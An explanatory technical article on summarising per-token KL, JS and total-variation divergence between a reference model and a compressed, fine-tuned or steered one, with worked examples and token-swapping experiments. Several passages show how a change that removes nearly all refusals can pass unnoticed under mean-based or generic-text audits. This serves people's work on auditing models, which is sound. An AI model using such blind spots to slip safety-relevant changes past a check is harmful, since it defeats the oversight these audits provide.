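# Summarising token-level divergence between language models when a few tokens decide behavior

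## What per-token divergence is and how it is summarised

Token-level divergence measures how much two language models differ. At each step of a text, it compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. Usually one is a *reference model* and the other is a *changed model* that developers have made from it by fine-tuning (further training), compression, or steering (altering the model's internal activity while it runs). The comparison yields one number per step, the *per-token divergence*, so a few pages of text yield thousands of numbers. To make these readable, people reduce them to a single *summary*, such as the mean or the maximum.

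Engineers and researchers compute such summaries to check that a compressed model still behaves like the original, to limit how far a model drifts in training, and to audit an intervention for side effects. Much of the appeal is that they take less compute than benchmarks. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that volunteers have published hundreds of compressed copies of one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and that running a full set of benchmarks on every copy would take a lot of compute. Computing a divergence takes only one pass of each model over some text. But a change in behavior may appear in only a handful of the thousands of per-token values, in which case whether anyone notices it depends on the choice of summary.

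### Next-token probabilities

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the typical size at 50,000 to 200,000 entries, though some newer models have more. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution.

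To write a response, software picks one token from this distribution, either the most likely one or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again, so a response of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 rounds. The model supplies the probability of each token xᵢ given all the tokens before it, written Pr(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁) in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these terms.

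Every token a model writes becomes part of the context for all later ones, so two models that differ slightly at the start can write quite different responses. After the first disagreement, they are predicting from different contexts. A per-token comparison avoids this by giving both models the same preceding text. The usual method is *teacher forcing*, which runs both models over one fixed text, regardless of what either would have written on its own.

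The first token of a reply gives an example of these distributions. *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and studying dialogue agents, reports that Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after a harmful request, because most of its refusals start with that word. After harmless requests, the probability is more spread out, and the most likely first token, "Here", gets only 0.26.

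### Three ways to compare two distributions

Let P be the reference model's next-token distribution at some position and Q the changed model's. The most common measure of the distance between them is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it in 1951). It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

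The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. Suppose the vocabulary had two tokens, "yes" and "no", with P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5). Then KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Reversing the order in the example gives a KL(Q‖P) of 0.511. The reference model commonly comes first in work on compression, which puts the weight on tokens that the reference model is likely to write. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to a token that P can produce.

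The *JS divergence* (Jensen–Shannon) removes both oddities by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

In the example, where M = (0.7, 0.3), the two KL terms are 0.116 and 0.087, and the JS divergence is 0.102 nats. The JS divergence stays the same if P and Q are swapped. It also cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, because M gives each token at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so no ratio inside the logarithm can exceed 2. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team chose it for these reasons in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of what reinforcement learning changes in a model, because they did not want a few extreme values to dominate their statistics.

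*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − Q(v)|

Here that is ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. The measure is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, where an event is any set of tokens (such as "the next token is a digit"). It runs from 0 to 1.

The three measures can differ in how much larger they make one change than another. If the probability of a refusing first token falls from 0.95 to 0.05, and a single alternative takes up the rest, KL divergence is 2.65, JS divergence is 0.49 and total variation is 0.90. If the probability falls to 0.001 instead, total variation rises only to 0.95 and JS divergence to 0.59, but KL divergence rises to 6.36. KL divergence keeps growing even when there is hardly any behavior left to change, so a single such position can account for much of an average.

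Many people compute the sums over only the most likely tokens rather than the whole vocabulary. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 248,320 tokens, and Nikolić and colleagues calculate that storing one full distribution takes about 485 kilobytes, against 480 bytes for the 60 most likely tokens. When computing KL divergence from these short lists, a token on the reference model's list may be missing from the changed model's. They give the missing token a fixed log-probability of −10, so that the penalty is large but finite. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) keeps the top 64 tokens and combines the rest into one. KL divergence over the full vocabulary was typically 1.003 times as large as this approximation.

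### From many values to one

Write d₁, d₂, …, dₙ for the per-token divergences along a text of n tokens. The summaries in common use are:

- the mean, (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n
- the median, the middle value once all n stand in order of size
- the p-th percentile, the smallest value that at least p percent of the dₜ do not exceed (so the median is, near enough, the 50th percentile)
- the maximum, the largest dₜ
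- the sum over a response, d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, which is n times the mean

The sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over responses that the reference model writes, equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete responses. This follows from the chain rule for KL divergence. The quantity is called *whole-response divergence*.

All of these are in use. Nikolić and colleagues use the mean over all positions in a text as their main measure, and try the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles as variants. When they score only response tokens, they pool the tokens of all responses, so a long response counts for more than a short one. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) takes the median within each text and then adds up the medians of 75 texts, to measure how predictions shift with the role, such as Assistant or User, under which a text appears.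 In reinforcement learning, the model that wrote the practice responses often differs slightly from the model in training. To limit the damage from this mismatch, *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the maximum, discarding a whole response from training if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold.

llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, prints most of these statistics at once. Its documentation page, *Perplexity*, gives the output for Llama 3 8B in two 16-bit number formats. The difference between the formats is very small, but the KL divergence values are still very uneven. The median is 0.000013 nats and the mean is 0.000025. The 99th percentile is 0.00022, the 99.9th is 0.0008, and the maximum is 0.0122, almost 500 times the mean.

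The same output has a 10th percentile of −0.000002. A true KL divergence cannot be negative, so this is a rounding error. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) examines such errors, mainly in PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, and finds that its official KL function is least reliable for the compressed models closest to the original. In one 16-bit setting, PyTorch's default averaging returned between 0 and 58 percent of the true KL divergence to an 8-bit copy, depending on how many positions went into each call. This alone is reason for some suspicion about rankings among very small means.

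For a rough sense of scale, llama.cpp lists these mean KL divergences for copies of Llama 3 8B compressed from 16 bits per weight: 0.0014 at about 8 bits, 0.0055 at 6 bits, 0.031 at 4 bits and 0.445 at 2 bits.

### Two changes with the same mean

Consider a harmful request and a 1,000-token response. The reference model starts with a refusing token 95 percent of the time. Assume that it always refuses after a refusing first token and always complies otherwise.

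Change A lowers the probability of the refusing token from 0.95 to 0.05, a KL divergence of 2.65 nats, and produces a divergence of 0.001 nats at each of the other 999 tokens. Change B produces a divergence of 0.003649 nats at every token, including the first.

| Summary of KL divergence (nats) | Change A | Change B | Which looks larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.003649 | 0.003649 | neither |
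| Sum over the response | 3.649 | 3.649 | neither |
| Median | 0.001 | 0.003649 | B |
| 99th percentile | 0.001 | 0.003649 | B |
| Maximum | 2.65 | 0.003649 | A |

The two changes have the same mean and the same sum. A has the smaller median and 99th percentile, by a factor of more than three. Its 99.9th percentile is also smaller, because the 999th of its 1,000 ordered values is still 0.001. Only the maximum is larger for A. On llama.cpp's scale, a mean of 0.003649 would fall between the 8-bit and the 6-bit copy, where few people would expect problems.

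Yet A removes nearly all refusals. Out of 1,000 attempts, the reference model refuses about 950 and the changed model about 50. B can change the refusal rate by at most about 4 percentage points, whatever the starting rate, because by Pinsker's inequality its divergence of 0.003649 at the first token limits total variation there to √(0.003649/2), or 0.043. For a starting rate of 0.95, solving the KL formula directly gives a narrower range, from about 0.929 to about 0.966.

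B is not necessarily harmless, because small changes at each token can add up when a behavior can occur at any point in the response. Suppose the reference model gives some rare word a probability of 0.0001 at every token. Raising this to 0.0041 produces a divergence of just under 0.003649 nats per token, so B could include this change. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance that the word appears at least once would rise from about 10 percent to about 98 percent, but a maximum divergence of 0.003649 would not reveal this increase.

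A is realistic in some respects. Its opening probability matches the one that *SDialog* measured, and its assumption that the first token settles refusal is close to one that people rely on. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes an existing shortcut that estimates how likely a model is to refuse by adding up the first-token probabilities of openings such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", without generating the response. A's unevenness is also plausible, since the Qwen Pilot Team found near-zero divergence at more than 83 percent of positions after one kind of reinforcement learning and more than 98 percent after another. However, A's exact figures are invented, and a real change would have more than one large value.

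### Large divergence and decisive tokens

A is serious because the divergence is large and the outcome depends on the token. A *decisive token* is one whose choice largely settles how the response turns out. Divergence cannot establish that a token is decisive. To test this, an experimenter fixes the token, has the model continue from there many times, and counts the outcomes, then does the same with a different token in its place.

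Suppose a position offers two tokens, a and b, and the same model continues in either case. The change in the refusal rate that comes from this position is then

(change in the probability of a) × (refusal rate after a − refusal rate after b)

Per-token divergence reflects only the first factor. In change A, the first factor is −0.9 and the second is 1, so refusals drop by 90 points. If the two openings had been "Sure" and "Certainly", the KL divergence could have been the same 2.65 nats, but the second factor would have been about zero.

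A large divergence can be harmless. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for differences between the preview and stable versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite at positions of high KL divergence. It divided each value by the summed entropies of the two distributions (entropy measures how spread out a distribution is) to favor positions where the models actively disagree over positions where both are unsure. It then sampled 20 short continuations from each model at the top-scoring positions. In one example, all 20 from the preview version began a formula with a double dollar sign, and all 20 from the stable version began it with a single one. This is nearly as large a disagreement as two models can have, but it affects only typesetting. Most of the other differences were also in formatting or minor wording, and the method found no behavioral differences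 more interesting than these. This suggests that a model's largest divergences can be a poor guide for auditing it, though short continuations would also miss a difference that appears only later in the response.

Divergence can also be high at words that look more important than a dollar sign. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a model with a 3-bit copy of itself on competition mathematics problems, and averaged the KL divergence separately for each word that the compressed model wrote. "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" had some of the highest averages. A line of reasoning can change direction at these words, but the averages alone do not show that the words are decisive, because a model may write "Wait", check its work and arrive at the answer it would have given anyway.

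A *divergence token* is a position where the two models, given the same preceding text, have different most likely tokens, or top tokens. The KL divergence there can be close to zero. With only two possible tokens, if the probability of one goes from 0.51 to 0.49, the top token changes and the KL divergence is 0.0008 nats. If it goes from 0.99 to 0.55, the top token stays the same and the KL divergence is 0.54 nats. On average, KL divergence is higher where the top tokens differ. *LightReasoner* (2025), which compares a stronger with a weaker model on reasoning problems, reports a mean of 1.99 at those positions and 0.166 where the top tokens agree. But a tenth of the positions where they agree had values above 0.4. Those shifts would not change the token chosen at that position if the model always writes its top token, but they could matter a good deal if it samples at random.

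Two changes to a model can produce the same mean divergence but affect its behavior very differently. Felicio compared two ways of compressing Google's Gemma-3-4B by setting some of its weights to zero, magnitude pruning and Wanda, matched so that both had a mean KL divergence of 0.10 nats on a set of school mathematics problems. They also changed the most likely token at nearly the same share of positions. Magnitude pruning lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

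*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) used an experiment that can identify a choice that decides whether a model refuses. It tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, on prompts that the model sometimes refused. The experiment fixed the opening sentence of the reasoning and sampled many completions from there. On these prompts, the opening sentence largely determined whether the model refused, and sentences with similar meanings could lead to opposite outcomes. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second model trained on the outputs of the same teacher. This supports the idea that refusal can depend on an early choice, but the choice here was a sentence of reasoning. In a model of this kind, the first token of the response need not determine refusal, so a sum of refusal probabilities at that position could look unchanged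 even if the refusal rate changed.

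## Choosing the text, positions and prompts on which divergence is measured

A per-token divergence depends on all the text before the token. To measure it, an experimenter picks prompts and responses to go with them, runs both models on this text, and compares their distributions at some or all positions. The experimenter then summarises the divergences, but no summary can recover a difference that the earlier choices left out.

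### Generic text or prompts that call for the behavior

People who compress models mostly measure divergence on generic text. Contributors to llama.cpp test on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, unless they note otherwise. Nikolić and colleagues also use WikiText, in 512-token stretches, for their main results. But encyclopedia articles contain no requests or replies, so a change that affects only replies to harmful requests will leave every summary on such text, including the maximum, unchanged.

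Adding a few relevant prompts helps only some summaries. Suppose ten of 1,000 prompts are harmful requests and every response is 1,000 tokens long. The divergence is 2.65 nats at the first token of the ten responses to harmful requests, as in change A, and 0.001 everywhere else. The mean over all million tokens is 0.00103, compared with 0.00365 for the harmful requests alone. The median and the 99.999th percentile are both 0.001. The maximum is 2.65, but a change in typesetting could also produce that value. Summarising each kind of prompt separately avoids this dilution.

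The choice of prompts also limits which behavior a finding covers. *Sparse but Critical* used problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with 32 responses to each, and found similar patterns on the 2025 competition, on science questions and on the models' training problems. These all test reasoning, so the finding that most positions barely changed may not carry over to refusals. When Nikolić and colleagues also tried responses to a mixture of instructions, KL divergence tracked their benchmark scores about as well, but none of their benchmarks measures refusals either.

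### Whose responses to score

The responses can come from the reference model, from the changed model or from neither. Nikolić and colleagues score the reference model's responses by default, with curated answers as an alternative. *Sparse but Critical* scores the changed model's responses to show how the base model would have to adapt to imitate it.

Suppose change A also makes the model give more detailed instructions whenever it complies with a harmful request. The reference model complies in about 1 of 20 responses, so about 19 of 20 reference-written responses don't show this second effect. In text from the changed model, about 19 of 20 responses comply, so the added detail is much more likely to show up in the mean. An audit for new behavior should therefore include text from the changed model.

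When each changed model is measured on its own responses, a difference between two models' mean divergences may come from the text rather than from the models. *Sparse but Critical* had a similar problem when it compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the large divergences fell mostly where the base model was uncertain, but it may have been uncertain partly because it was processing the fine-tuned model's text. Using the same fixed text for every changed model avoids this problem, and the reference model has to process that text only once.

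### The direction of KL divergence

Summing the per-token KL(P‖Q) over each response from the reference model P, then averaging across responses, gives the whole-response KL(P‖Q). Doing the same with KL(Q‖P) on responses from the changed model Q gives the whole-response KL(Q‖P), which reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly uses to keep a model close to its starting point. Summing KL(P‖Q) over the changed model's responses gives neither whole-response divergence, though each per-token value is still correct for its position.

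The direction of the KL divergence also affects which differences look large. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.0001 in the reference model P and 0.1 in the changed model Q. KL(P‖Q) is 0.105 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 0.596, because the second gives the thousandfold ratio a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.0001. If the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the two values are swapped. So KL(P‖Q) is more sensitive when a model stops doing something, such as refusing, and KL(Q‖P) is more sensitive when it starts doing something new.

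### Why both models read the same text

In *free generation*, each model writes its own response. This is the natural way to count refusals or correct answers, but a poor way to measure per-token divergence, because the preceding text can differ between responses. If one unchanged model answers the same request twice, for example, one response may begin with "I" and the other with "Here". The distributions for the second token will then be very different, entirely because of the word before it. Comparing two different models this way would mix this effect with the effect of the change between the models.

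Even a tiny change soon makes two freely written responses diverge. Li and colleagues describe how two programs running the same model round differently because they add numbers in different orders. The effect is negligible for one token but compounds over a long response. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, measure closeness by the overlap of the two models' next-token distributions, which is 1 minus their total variation. This is the probability that both models pick the same token when their random draws are linked to make agreement as likely as possible. They treat a compressed model as practically indistinguishable from the original if the average overlap is at least 0.99. Yet if the overlap is exactly 0.99 at every position, the chance that two responses are still identical is at most 37 percent after 100 tokens and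 below 1 percent after 500.

Teacher forcing gives both models the same preceding text. Nikolić and colleagues first run the reference model over each prompt and response and store its distributions. They then run the changed model over the same tokens and compare its distributions with the stored ones.

The drawback is that divergence may be measured on text that the changed model would rarely generate. Under change A, 95 percent of the reference model's responses open with a refusing token, compared with only 5 percent of the changed model's. Divergences later in those refusals count in full toward the mean, although few of the changed model's own responses would reach those positions. Teacher forcing also produces no new responses, so counting flips still requires free generation.

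### All positions or the response only

A model writes the response but not the prompt, so Nikolić and colleagues also offer a response-only measurement. Both models receive the whole prompt, but only their predictions of response tokens are scored. If the prompt has m tokens and the whole text has n, the scored positions run from m to n − 1, because position t predicts token t + 1.

The last token of the prompt is therefore the first scored position. A program that starts one position late misses the prediction of the first response token. For change A, that mistake would reduce the maximum from 2.65 to 0.001 and the mean from 0.003649 to 0.001, so a change that removes nearly all refusals would look harmless.

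Scoring the prompt as well as the response can raise or lower the mean. If a 3,000-token prompt precedes A's 1,000-token response and the divergence is 0.001 at each prompt token, the mean over the whole text falls to 0.0017. If the divergence is 0.005 at each prompt token, the mean rises to 0.0047 and the median rises from 0.001 to 0.005. The maximum is 2.65 in both cases.

### Storing the top k tokens

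Storing full distributions for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B takes about 485 kilobytes per position, or about 500 gigabytes for a million positions. For the Wikitext-2 test set, llama.cpp's files take 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3, which has a larger vocabulary. These files store 16-bit values, and JohannesGaessler (2024), a llama.cpp developer, warned that the rounding can matter when the compressed model is very close to the original, such as one compressed to 8 or 6 bits.

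Nikolić and colleagues reduce this with a *top-k* method, which keeps only the k most likely tokens. At k = 60, a position takes 480 bytes, so a million positions need less than half a gigabyte. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find S_P, the k most likely tokens under the reference model, and S_Q, the k most likely under the changed model.
2. Renormalise each list, dividing its probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1. Call the results P̃ and Q̃.
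3. Sum over the reference model's list: KLₖ = Σ P̃(v) · (log P̃(v) − log Q̃(v)), for every v in S_P.
4. Where a token in S_P is missing from S_Q, use −10 for log Q̃(v).

The floor of −10, which keeps the sum finite, corresponds to a probability of about 0.000045.

The floor can have a large effect. Suppose P gives four tokens the probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and Q swaps the middle two. The full KL divergence is 0.29 nats. With k = 2, S_P holds the first and second tokens, and S_Q the first and third. The first token contributes nothing because its renormalised probability is ⅔ in both models. The second is missing from S_Q, so it contributes ⅓ · (log ⅓ + 10) = 2.97, about ten times the correct total. Such an error is much less likely at k = 60, because tokens near the end of a list that long usually have tiny probabilities in both models, but if it happens, a single position could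 set the maximum. The floor can also cause a small error in the other direction. A missing token with P̃(v) below 0.000045 contributes a negative amount, so KLₖ can fall slightly below zero.

Renormalising can hide a change altogether. Suppose both models have the same 60 tokens on their lists, in the same proportions, but the list's total probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60. The changed model picks a token from outside the list 40 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. KLₖ is zero, while the full KL divergence is at least 0.45. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), which restricts both distributions to a single list, warns for this reason that such a calculation is not just a version of full KL divergence that takes less compute. Nikolić and colleagues leave out the remaining tokens because, they argue, software in practice samples only from the top few. This is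 sound if the software does cut off the rest, but some applications sample from the full distribution.

Other ways of shortening the calculation have different errors. Felicio's method, which combines all remaining tokens into one, would detect the shift from 0.99 to 0.60, and its result is never higher than the full KL divergence. For JS divergence, *Focus on the Core* (2026) proves that leaving tokens out causes an error of at most log 2 times their total probability under the midpoint distribution. If that total is 1 percent, the error is at most 0.007 nats. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) adds one random token from outside the list and weights it so that the estimate is correct on average.

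*Sparse but Critical* instead truncates each distribution with the *top-p* rule used in sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p. The comparison then covers only tokens the models could generate under that rule. Truncation can also turn small differences into exact zeros. With p = 0.7, if the top token has a probability of 0.95 in one model and 0.75 in the other, both truncated distributions contain only that token. Truncation did not explain the large share of near-zero values, which persisted at other settings of p and with estimates of the full distributions.

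A few of the most probable tokens may cover most of the probability. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that 16 were enough in its experiments. But computing the divergence over only the top k tokens does not necessarily save time. In *JuDi* (2026), computing KL divergence over the full vocabulary was 1.8 times as fast as the fastest top-k version, because finding the top tokens took more time than the shorter sum saved.

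### Estimates from one token per position

Some programs keep only the probability that each model gave to the token written. For a token x written by the reference model, let r = Q(x)/P(x). *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three estimators of KL(P‖Q) that need only r. The test used pairs of normal distributions, not language models, with one small and one larger true divergence. The table shows each estimator's bias and standard deviation (SD) relative to the true divergence.

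| Estimator | Formula | Bias at 0.005 nats | SD at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | SD at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | ½ (log r)² | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

k1 is correct on average but very noisy, because it is negative whenever the changed model gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does. k2 is never negative and much less noisy when the models are close, but its bias grows as they move apart. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. This term averages zero, so it introduces no bias, and it offsets much of k1's noise.

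None of these estimates gives the exact divergence at a single position. In the earlier example, with P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), the KL divergence is 0.368, but k3 is 0.143 if the reference model writes "yes" and 2.39 if it writes "no". The average, 0.9 · 0.143 + 0.1 · 2.39, is the correct 0.368. Over 1,000 such positions, however, the median of k3 would almost certainly be 0.143 and the maximum 2.39, while the true median and maximum are both 0.368. Sampled-token estimates can therefore replace exact values in a mean or a sum, but not in a median, a percentile or a maximum.

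Li and colleagues recommend k2 for finding outliers when full distributions are unavailable. They describe numerical faults that can change a token's probability by a factor of about 900. k2 is 23.1 whether the probability rises or falls by that factor, so one threshold catches both. k3 is 892 for the rise and 5.8 for the fall, so a threshold suited to rises could miss falls. They recommend k3 for averaging, where it is unbiased. Their formal guarantees require exact KL divergence.

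k3's low noise is not guaranteed for language models. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and estimated its whole-response divergence from the original. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The fine-tuned model wrote these responses, so r here is the original model's probability divided by the fine-tuned model's. Occasionally the fine-tuned model still wrote a negative review, which the original had found far more likely, and r became enormous. The trouble was worst on neutral and negative prompts. The team attributes k3's low average to numerical instability in computing r.

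A better option, tested in the same experiment, is to compute the exact KL divergence at each position of the sampled responses and add up the results. This gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. Amini and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased and never noisier than k1. It needs both full distributions at every position, which can take too much memory during training. *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore sums over only the top k tokens, and reports results close to the exact calculation with almost no noise.

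Sampled-token estimates also depend on how the text was produced. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, k3 is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the model whose distribution comes first in the KL divergence. On a Wikipedia article, which neither model wrote, the average of k3 estimates neither KL(P‖Q) nor KL(Q‖P). The same problem arises if the software always picked the most likely token, because the response is then not a random sample from the model. Exact per-token divergences do not have this restriction, since they compare the two distributions at each position regardless of which token comes next.

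## Experiments that swap or mask the few tokens where models differ

Two kinds of experiment can show whether the tokens where two models differ cause a difference in their behavior. In *token swapping*, one model writes most of a response, and the other supplies the tokens at positions where their distributions differ. If the response is as good as the second model's own, those few tokens were enough to produce the second model's behavior. In *token masking*, a new model is trained on text that another model wrote, but the training ignores selected tokens. If the new model picks up less of some behavior, those tokens helped to pass it on.

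### How reinforcement learning changes the distributions

In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team compared a reference model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two models trained from it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Qwen2.5-32B is a base model, meaning it has had no further training for any particular use. One training recipe, SimpleRL, limits how far the model can move away from the base model. The other, DAPO, has no penalty for moving away and allows larger increases in a token's probability. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model gets 8 percent of its attempts right, the SimpleRL model 26 percent and the DAPO model 45 percent.

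The JS divergence from the base model is near zero at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on 42,000 example answers produced far more positions of high divergence and raised the values throughout the response. The examples came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, so some of this extra divergence may reflect a new writing style rather than the training method.

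Where the divergence was high (above 0.1 nats), reinforcement learning mostly reordered tokens that already had high probability under the base model. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three at more than 90 percent of these positions for SimpleRL and more than 80 percent for DAPO. Both models had the same top token at about 30 percent of the high-divergence positions, so a count of divergence tokens would exclude them.

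The word at a position is a poor predictor of whether the models differ there. Under DAPO, "the" was one of the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, but divergence was low at the great majority of its occurrences.

### Swapping tokens during generation

The swapping procedure needs a main model, a donor model and a threshold ε for the JS divergence. It builds a response as follows:

1. Both models read the prompt and the response so far, and each produces a next-token distribution.
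2. The program computes the JS divergence between the two distributions.
3. If the divergence exceeds ε, the program draws the next token from the donor model. Otherwise it draws from the main model.
4. It appends the token and returns to step 1, until the response ends or reaches 8,000 tokens.

The team also set a budget of k swaps, after which the main model finished the response alone. Raising k step by step shows how accuracy depends on the number of swaps. In the forward direction, the base model is the main model and the trained model is the donor, which tests whether the trained model's tokens are enough for the base model to match the trained model's accuracy. In the reverse direction, the models trade roles, which tests whether the trained model can keep its accuracy without those tokens.

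Many swaps change nothing because the donor draws the same token the main model would have written. The table therefore gives the average number of swaps per response and the average number that changed the token.

| Competition and trained model | Direction | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps | Swaps | Changed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | forward | 8.2% | over 25% | 75 | 38 (3.9%) |
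| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | reverse | 25.5% | under 8.3% | 51 | 29 (5.0%) |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | forward | 8.2% | over 44% | 410 | 280 (7.8%) |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | reverse | 44.8% | under 8.5% | 258 | 173 (10.1%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | forward | 5.3% | over 14% | 26 | 13 (1.5%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | reverse | 12.7% | under 4% | 53 | 31 (4.7%) |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | forward | about 5% | over 33% | 326 | 230 (6.5%) |
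| AIME 2025, DAPO | reverse | 32% | under 4.5% | 261 | 181 (9.9%) |

On AIME 2024, swapping in 38 SimpleRL tokens per response raised the base model to roughly the SimpleRL model's accuracy, and swapping 29 base-model tokens into each SimpleRL response brought accuracy back down. DAPO's larger gain took 280 tokens to reproduce and 173 to undo. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 SimpleRL tokens did slightly better than the SimpleRL model. The team suggests that mixing the two models' tokens avoids some of the SimpleRL model's failures, but the test has only 30 problems, so a gap of one or two points may be chance.

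Mistral-Small-24B, from another developer, showed a similar pattern, but only after the team lowered the forward threshold to 0.002. For Qwen2.5-32B, the threshold ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. So no single value of JS divergence separates the positions that matter from the rest in every model.

The share of high-divergence positions also depends on the text. In SimpleRL's own responses, fewer than 2 percent of positions had more than near-zero divergence. In the forward experiment on AIME 2024, swaps took place at 7.6 percent of positions, likely in part because the base model wrote most of the text. The swap percentages are also averages over responses, so a short response counts as much as a long one.

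Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, found that swapping tokens can help even when the two models differ in size. When an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model supplied about 8 percent of the tokens for a 0.6-billion-parameter base model, the base model recovered most of the larger model's performance on mathematics problems. They used cross-entropy to decide where to swap tokens. Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the base model's entropy, so it selects positions where the base model is unsure as well as positions where the two models differ.

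### How much of the recovery is automatic

Full recovery is less surprising given that a threshold of zero would guarantee it. Every position where the models differ at all would then get its token from the donor model, so the mixed responses would have exactly the donor's distribution.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested token replacement with models that always wrote their most likely token. A program replaced the base model's token wherever the trained model ranked a different one first. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly for all four pairs of models, with only 1.0 to 4.1 percent of tokens replaced. But the text received the trained model's top token at practically every position, so it was bound to match the response that the trained model would have written alone, and therefore its accuracy.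 The experiment shows that the two models' top tokens seldom differ.

In a second version of the experiment, Akgül and colleagues used the trained model's top token only where the base model's entropy was above 1.2, and kept the base model's token elsewhere. This version could have failed, because it left in place the disagreements where the base model was confident. Accuracy still matched the trained model's for one pair of models and came close for another, and it improved substantially on the base model's for the remaining two. The disagreements at confident positions seem to have mattered little, at least in the first two pairs.

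*Sparse but Critical* used thresholds well above zero, so its recovery was not guaranteed either. For a version of the procedure that uses KL divergence, the paper proves that the whole-response divergence of the mixture from the donor model is at most the threshold ε times the average number of unswapped positions. With ε = 0.03 and 1,000 such positions, this bound is 30 nats, which allows the two to behave completely differently. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that accuracy differs by at most 10 points only if the whole-response divergence is at most 0.02 nats, or 0.00002 per unswapped position.

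The experiment therefore tests whether the small divergences matter. In the first section's change B, small shifts at every token added up to a large change in behavior. Something similar could have happened here, since the base model wrote about 88 to 97 percent of the tokens in the forward experiments, and its distributions differed slightly from the trained model's at many of them. If those small differences had contributed much to the gain in accuracy, the mixture would have fallen short of the trained model.

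### Whether the positions or the tokens matter

To test whether a better model's tokens help wherever they are inserted, *Sparse but Critical* includes a control for DAPO on AIME 2024 that takes the trained model's tokens at random positions. Accuracy rose only slowly with the number of swaps, but that number includes swaps that left the token unchanged. Most random swaps probably changed nothing, because the two models usually have almost the same distribution at a random position, and after top-p truncation there is often only one token that either model could produce. The control shows that random positions are a poor place to intervene, but it does not compare equal numbers of changed tokens.

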